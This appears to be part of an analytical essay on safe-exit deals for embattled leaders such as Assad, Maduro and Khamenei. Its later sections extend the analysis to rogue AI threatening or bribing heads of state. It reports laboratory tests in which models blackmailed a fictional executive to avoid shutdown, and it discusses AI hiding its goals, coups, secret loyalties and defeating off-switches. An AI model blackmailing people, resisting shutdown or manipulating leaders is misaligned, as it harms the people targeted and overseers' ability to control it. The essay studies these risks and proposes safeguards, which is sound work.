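Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, though he had once seemed a clear example of a leader with no safe exit, and Krcmaric's 2020 book lists him among those who chose to keep fighting. His flight suggests that the identity of the host matters more than the general legal climate. It does not refute the theory, because Russia is outside the Court and much better able than Nigeria to resist Western pressure. Assad's exile did not shorten the war, since the rebels had almost reached Damascus when he left. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say*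 (2026), he now lives cut off from outside communication and is effectively confined. Russia has kept him alive and out of court, but a leader hoping for a pleasant retirement might value that exile at well below 0.6.

### Maduro's reported refusals

Accounts of the offers to Maduro differ. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture* relays a Washington Post investigation based on government documents and interviews with nearly 20 officials. The investigation describes efforts by Russians, Turks, Qataris, the Catholic Church and others to find him a refuge. On Christmas Eve 2025, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told the American ambassador that Russia was ready to take him. A person familiar with the offer said that Maduro could have kept his money and that Vladimir Putin would have guaranteed his security. The Vatican complained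 that the published parts of the conversation did not accurately reflect it.

The New York Times reported that the United States had given Maduro an ultimatum around December 23 to resign and go to Turkey. Senator Lindsey Graham supported that account, saying that Maduro could have been in Turkey instead of New York. But Turkish Minute (2026) reports that on January 7 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said Turkey had received no such proposal. Both accounts could be true if American officials named Turkey as a destination without asking its government. In that case, Maduro would have had no promise from Turkey to accept him.

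Accounts also differ on why Maduro refused. The Post's sources say he thought he could survive until the next elections. American officials call the offers generous, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Maduro had several chances to avoid capture. But diplomatic sources cited by the Spanish newspaper ABC say he asked for complete immunity, economic guarantees and a comfortable life in Russia, and did not get them. If so, he may have been willing to leave on better terms.

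Maduro does not seem to have thought he was out of time. Michigan Public's *The rise and fall of Nicolás Maduro* (2026), an NPR profile, describes a New Year's Eve interview in which he said Venezuela was ready for American oil investment. Three days later, he was in a New York jail. In Leader A's terms, he may have overestimated his chance of survival so much that even a fairly reliable promise of safe exit looked worse than waiting.

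Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and cooperated with Washington by releasing political prisoners and agreeing to export oil to the United States. Downes told Defense Priorities, in *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), that the operation might turn out to be more a decapitation of the regime than a full regime change. Rodríguez's cooperation fits the theory of threats and promises well. She had reason to believe that defiance was dangerous, because the United States had just shown it would act against a Venezuelan leader, and that cooperation would let her stay, because American officials had already decided they preferred working with Maduro's loyalists to installing the opposition.

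### The killing of Khamenei

On February 28, 2026, a joint American and Israeli airstrike in Tehran killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's supreme leader for 36 years. Once a leader is dead, threats can no longer change his decisions, and the effect of his death on the war depends on whoever can give orders in his place and on what the attackers offer them.

Khamenei's death did not immediately bring down the state he led. *After Khamenei and Maduro, Putin knows he could be next* (Chkhaidze, 2026), an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, described Iran as in chaos but treated the collapse of the Islamic Republic as only a possibility. Under Iran's constitution, an elected body of clerics chooses a new supreme leader, and the Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful military force, have their own commanders. Killing Khamenei could not end the war by itself, because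 his successors still had to accept terms on Iran's behalf.

In Angola, peace came about six weeks after Jonas Savimbi's death, but UNITA was already losing on the ground, and the government offered its fighters an amnesty and its leaders a place in politics. An airstrike creates none of these conditions. Khamenei's successors would have to make peace with governments that had just killed their leader, and those from his inner circle might share the blame for his policies. The successors would have strong evidence that the threat to their lives was real and much less reason to trust a promise of restraint.

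Chkhaidze argues that Putin has learned from the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam that compromise with the West does not bring safety, and that the events of 2026 have deepened his fear. Not all of these cases support that lesson. Maduro and Saddam refused to leave, and Khamenei stayed in power until his death, so their fates show the danger of holding on at least as clearly as the danger of yielding. Gaddafi's disarmament and Taylor's exile are better evidence that a leader who makes a deal may suffer for it later. Iran is a more limited example, since Israel attacked it in June 2025 during its nuclear talks with the United States.

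### The evidence for private deals

Researchers know much less about private deals than about prolonged wars. Prolonged wars leave public records of dates, deaths and peace talks, which let Goemans, Prorok and Krcmaric compare many cases. Their estimates are imprecise and open to other explanations, but other researchers can check them. There is no comparable list of leaders who were secretly offered safety. Records of exile include leaders who accepted refuge but omit most who refused it, so nobody can calculate how often such offers succeed.

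Many reports that a leader refused safe exit come from the side that offered it, which has a reason to exaggerate how generous the offer was, especially after it has used force. A government named as a possible host may want to deny involvement, and the leader may deny having negotiated. In Maduro's case, his captors have spoken publicly about the offers, but he has not given a full account of what he heard or believed.

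Most of these cases are also poor examples of a private deal, because the leader did not clearly trade away anything of the country's. Taylor gave up his office, and Liberia was probably better off without him. Maduro's invitation to American oil companies comes closer, but he might have welcomed their investment anyway, and Venezuela could have gained from it. The same doubt applies to Rodríguez's oil agreement. To show that either leader traded the country's interests for personal safety, a researcher would need evidence that the country could have obtained better terms and that the leader accepted worse ones in return for protection.

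Krcmaric has tried to get closer to such evidence through the testimony of arrested leaders, the recollections of diplomats who helped arrange exiles and the accounts of dead rulers' deputies. All of these people have reputations to protect, but comparing their accounts can at least show where they conflict. Maduro's prosecution in New York may add testimony about the offers he received, although he has pleaded not guilty and will choose carefully what to say about why he might have wanted to leave.

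## Heads of state whose survival an AI threatens

In every case so far, the enemy that threatened a leader or promised them safety was a group of people. Some AI safety researchers think an AI could one day make similar threats or promises. They call an AI misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want from it, and rogue if people can no longer control it. A rogue AI might threaten to kill a head of state, or offer them protection and power in return for their country's cooperation.

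### What AI researchers have proposed

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for electricity and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. In a strongly hierarchical government, it could get that help by influencing the leader, who influences everyone below. They suggest that it could persuade a dictator to serve its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. It could also break into computers to obtain money or material for blackmail. They think autocracies may be especially vulnerable because they lack some of the checks that stop leaders from taking unwarranted risks.

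This would be a private deal if the leader traded something that belonged to the country for his own political advantage. Technological advantages are harder to classify, since new weapons might benefit the country too, at least at first.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares rogue AIs to the Spanish conquistadors in the Americas, who allied with some local powers against others. A rogue AI could likewise play states off against one another. It could give advanced weapons to countries that lag behind, in return for protection and resources, and build hidden means of control into the technology. It could also hack phone cameras and microphones to track a rebellion, and assassinate selected people.

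In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to a conflict between AI and humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would perform in a war and nobody can reliably read its plans from its inner workings. He also expects AI's power to grow quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps, which is the kind of shift that leads to war in Powell's model.

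Some concessions would shift power between people and an AI. Accepting an off-switch would take away most of the AI's ability to resist later demands, while letting the AI improve itself would weaken people's ability to resist its demands to some degree. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either point, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

He treats humanity as one side and sets aside the motives of particular leaders, which he thinks nobody can forecast. Like Fearon's, his model therefore leaves out the conflict of interest between a leader and a country. He suggests, however, that leaders might start a war against AI systems to divert attention from the jobs those systems had destroyed. His analysis covers only AIs about as powerful as humanity. A far stronger AI would have little reason to bargain, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

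These arguments all concern what could happen. No study has tested how a head of state would respond to a threat or an offer from an AI.

### Laboratory tests of blackmail

The closest experiments involve AI models that threatened a fictional company executive. In the best-known of them, released on June 20, 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* describes a scenario in which an AI agent called Alex could read the company's emails. Alex learned that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. When Anthropic's Claude 4 played Alex, it emailed Kyle that the board and others would receive details of the affair "if you proceed with decommissioning me."

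Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that some models used blackmail in nearly every run. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI quotes the reasoning that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, wrote before one threat. The model described an "explicit imminent threat of termination" and concluded that its best strategic move was to use sensitive information about Kyle as leverage. The commentary claims that the threat of replacement and the incentives it created best explain the behavior, but does not claim that the model had real intentions or experiences.

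The researchers designed the scenario to produce this result. According to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, models were willing to take harmful actions when the researchers closed off ethical options. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* notes that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

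*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a later replication, had a very different result. It repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage to test a prompting method that might reduce harmful acts. No model committed the harmful act even with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the method had nothing to reduce. The models may have become better behaved, or they may have recognized a scenario that had been public for a year. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, which would help separate these explanations.

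These tests also measure only part of what matters for a leader. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses a version of the blackmail test, counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the executive and implies that private information will come out unless the executive complies. Reporting the executive to someone else does not count. This matches Schelling's point that a threat has to leave its target a choice. But the executive is fictional, so the test cannot show whether a real person would give in, or whether the model would keep the secret afterward.

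Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had not seen this kind of misbehavior outside simulations. That statement is more than a year old, and it was about AI systems at work in general, not threats to heads of state. A leader who received such a threat would have good reason to hide it.

### What the findings on war would imply

There is no direct evidence of how heads of state act when an AI threatens their survival, so each step below is an inference from research on what leaders have done when other people threatened them. Some of those findings are disputed even for ordinary wars.

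Truncated punishment could lead to either resistance or surrender. A leader who expects the AI to kill him whatever he does loses nothing by resisting, however poor the odds. If he expects it to kill everyone else too, his interests are the same as the country's, but they diverge if the AI offers to spare only him. He may then accept any terms, like the leader in the first example who expected to be almost safe after a settlement. A threat to one person could therefore be more useful to an AI than a threat to everyone.

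A leader who is losing an ordinary war might also gamble on an AI, as on any other untested weapon. Suppose Leader A has a 10 percent chance of keeping power after a settlement, and the army has no other plan. A hastily tested military AI has a 20 percent chance of reversing the war and an 80 percent chance of escaping control. If A cares only about keeping power, A will deploy it, because 20 percent is better than 10. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, makes the related point that armies may rush poorly vetted AI into service if they think their country's existence is in danger. Leader A would do so even if only A's own survival were at stake.

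Culpability for deploying an AI might affect a leader's choices as culpability for starting a war does. Suppose an air-defense system begins to ignore orders. If the leader who approved it reports the failure, he has a 20 percent chance of keeping office and otherwise expects prison. He will try to fix it secretly if he thinks that has more than a 20 percent chance of working. A successor who had opposed the system, and who has an 80 percent chance of keeping office after reporting the failure, would try a secret repair only if he thought it had more than an 80 percent chance of working. Secrecy would give the AI more time and something to blackmail the leader with.

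The evidence that culpable leaders prolong wars is stronger for civil wars than for wars between states. The public might also forgive a decision to deploy AI if every rival country had done the same.

A leader with a small winning coalition might be more likely to survive a private deal, because there would be fewer supporters to compensate. The AI might supply the money. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI could steal from cryptocurrency wallets and use the money to influence people. But money might not satisfy supporters who thought the deal endangered their own lives. Researchers also still disagree about whether coalition size has the predicted effects on war.

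Elected leaders would not necessarily be safer, because the laws that protect them in retirement are much less effective against an AI that can arrange an assassination.

### Whether a leader served by AI still needs supporters

AI could also change who belongs to the winning coalition. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse illegal orders. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. After a coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace those who helped carry it out. The coup would not require automating the whole army first, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

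Selectorate theory, which Forethought does not use, implies that a leader who replaces supporters with AI saves little money if even one remaining person could bring him down by defecting. In the simplified model with a budget of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000, a leader who needs ten supporters pays them about 10 a year in total. Replacing nine of them with AI hardly reduces that total, because a challenger can now offer the whole budget to the one who remains.

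Someone may still have that power without the leader knowing. Forethought warns that an AI could be secretly loyal to someone, such as an executive at the company that built it. A president who replaced his generals with such an AI might then depend on that person, whom he has never had to satisfy.

If the AI is secretly misaligned, the leader's survival depends on the AI itself. Forethought thinks a coup that relies on such an AI might succeed until the AI seizes power from the person who launched the coup. The leader could not count on buying the AI's loyalty, since private goods might be worth nothing to it.

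If an AI really were loyal and protected a leader from his own officers, he would have less reason to prolong a losing war, because defeat would carry less risk of a coup. But he would also be freer to make a private deal, because fewer people at home could punish him for it.

### When one state makes a deal

A leader's decision to yield could affect other countries too. Suppose several states are resisting a rogue AI together. A leader who resists successfully keeps power, which is worth 1, and one who fails is punished, which is worth 0. The AI offers each leader personal protection worth 0.6, and *q* is again the chance that it keeps its promise. A leader yields if 0.6*q* is greater than the chance that resistance succeeds.

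If all the states resist, they have a 50 percent chance of success, so a leader will accept the AI's offer only if *q*, the leader's trust in the AI, is above 0.83. If one state leaves and the chance falls to 20 percent, the others will accept if their *q* is above 0.33. A leader with a *q* of 0.9 will therefore accept, which may lead those with a *q* of 0.5 to accept as well, although they would otherwise have resisted.

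Other leaders may give in before any state has left. A leader who thinks there is a chance *r* that another state will leave puts the chance of successful resistance at 0.5 − 0.3*r*. The table shows when he gives in.

| Leader's trust in the AI's promise (*q*) | Value of yielding | When the leader yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | Never, even if another state leaves |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | If another state is more than 67% likely to leave |
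| 0.7 | 0.42 | If another state is more than 27% likely to leave |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | Even if every other state is certain to resist |

A convincing rumor of a deal could therefore do as much damage as a real one. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail, and that AI could help create that impression by breaking into military communications. The same methods might persuade one president that another had already given in.

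The populations would not want any of these deals if surrender brought them nothing, because they would do better to resist even with a 20 percent chance of success. A leader who yields also ignores the harm to the other countries, whose chance of success falls by 30 percentage points.

The example depends on one state being very important to the resistance, perhaps because it controls many of the data centers that the AI runs on. If losing a small state reduced the resistance's chance of success only from 50 to 48 percent, *q* would still have to be above 0.80. The AI would then have to win over many leaders, and each approach would give someone another chance to expose it.

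### Where the analogy may fail

Exile protects a leader only if his enemy cannot reach him there. Russia could shelter Assad because his enemies at home and abroad had little power there. A rogue AI might be able to act in every country with an internet connection. Goldstein observes that armies usually lose strength with distance, which has helped keep peace between countries on different continents. He sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The AI itself might then be the only one able to guarantee the leader's safety.

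Perhaps nobody else could make an AI keep its word. A court cannot imprison an AI, and Goldstein notes that it may have no civilians or cities that people could threaten in return. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. The first AI to make such an offer would also have no record of restraint to make its promise more believable.

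The AI could start building such a record. If it needed to win over several leaders in turn, it would have a reason to treat the first one well, because the others would be watching. That reason would disappear once it had won over the last leader it needed.

An AI might also need each leader only briefly. Bengio and colleagues argue that a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal only until it could take over without human help. Suppose a leader values protection at 0.6 because he expects it to last twenty years, but the AI will need him for only two. If every year counts equally, the offer is worth about 0.06, and a leader who understood this would resist even with a 10 percent chance of success. By contrast, the United States had a continuing reason to work with Delcy Rodríguez after capturing Maduro, because it needed someone to govern Venezuela.

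Such promises don't last long, so leaders may reject private deals, which would protect their countries. But a leader might overestimate how long he will be useful, or accept a deal that gives him two more years because he otherwise expects to die tomorrow.

The leader may also be unable to deliver what the AI wants, as Bethmann Hollweg could not impose his war aims on the German high command. An AI that needed electricity or computers might do better to approach the people who run power stations and data centers. Bengio and colleagues mention that an AI could pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks. If so, heads of state may not be the people a rogue AI would most want to threaten.

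Another difference is that the leader may not know he has an enemy. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than humanity would have good reason to hide its goals, and that trying to persuade people could expose its plans. It might take that risk if it expected its developers to replace it soon. Otherwise, it could pose as a loyal adviser and nudge the leader toward choices that helped it. The leader could then give away control of the country's weapons without deciding to yield.

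### Promises that people could check

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online post edited in July 2026, suggests that advanced AIs could instead make credible commitments that people cannot. Two AIs could show each other the procedures they will use to bargain. For example, one might commit to accept no less than half of a disputed resource unless it can prove that the other would eventually accept less. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside an AI, might let each side check that the other's commitment is real.

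The post models two AIs dealing with each other and assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that neither has private information. To judge whether an AI's commitment was credible, a president would have to rely on experts, who might themselves depend on other AI systems to read the evidence. Forethought warns that outside auditors could miss a secret loyalty if the company they were checking had much better AI than they did. The president would also need to know that the commitment bound every copy of the AI and any successor it created.

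If people could solve these problems, a government and an AI might be able to make a lasting peace. Verifiable promises would weaken the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, because an AI that became stronger could not simply abandon the deal.

But verifiable promises would also make private deals more attractive. If all states resist and have a 50 percent chance of success, a leader whose trust in the AI's offer rises from 0.5 to 0.95 switches from resisting to yielding, because the offer is now worth 0.57. A reliable promise from the AI to a whole country could end a war on tolerable terms, but an equally reliable promise to its president could persuade him to surrender the country. It therefore matters who receives the promise and whether anyone else can see its terms.

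### Safeguards for leaders under threat

Research on war gives some support for sharing important decisions, preparing for succession and protecting leaders who refuse to yield. All of it is about conflicts between people, so it can only suggest which safeguards are worth trying against an AI.

Threatening one person is less likely to force a decision if several people must approve it. Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons require several people's approval. If three officials each have a 30 percent chance of giving in to a threat, and they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is less than 3 percent. That chance would be higher if the AI threatened them all at once or if each feared that the others had already given in.

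The same rule would be dangerous for switching an AI off, because if all three had to agree, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one would give in and block the decision. A safer design would require several people to approve giving an AI more control but let any one of them revoke it. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. But if any official could use it, an enemy could disable the country's defenses by threatening just one of them.

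The historical evidence for requiring leaders to share decisions is only modest. Officers and cabinets have sometimes stopped or removed leaders, but a second person's approval does little if that person also fears losing office, as Bethmann Hollweg may have in January 1917.

An AI would gain little by threatening a leader who had a successor ready and could hand over power at once. American presidents can already hand over power temporarily under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. But a successor can be more cooperative than the leader before, as happened in Venezuela in 2026. The AI might even try to frighten a leader into stepping aside for someone it had already won over. The successors would need protection too, and ideally the AI would not know in advance who they were.

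Protecting leaders who refuse to yield would make resistance less frightening. Suppose a secure shelter raises the value of failed resistance from 0 to 0.2. If resistance has a 20 percent chance of success, it is then worth 0.36, and a leader yields only if *q* is above 0.60, compared with 0.33 without the shelter. At a 50 percent chance, resistance is worth 0.60, and no promise from the AI could be worth more. But a shelter that the AI can find or break into might not raise the value of failed resistance at all.

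Governments have more control over what happens to leaders at home. They could promise not to prosecute a leader who promptly reports a threat or an AI failure, which would weaken the AI's blackmail and give a leader who is at fault less reason to hide it. Goemans's figures on punishment suggest that leaders can retire safely where power changes hands under the rules, but they do not show that offering safe retirement would change a leader's behavior.

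A promise of immunity could also make leaders careless about deploying AI. The voters in Downs and Rocke's model faced the same problem in deciding whether to forgive leaders who stopped losing wars. Limiting immunity to leaders who had followed safety rules before the failure would reduce this risk, but leaders who had broken them would then have the most to hide.
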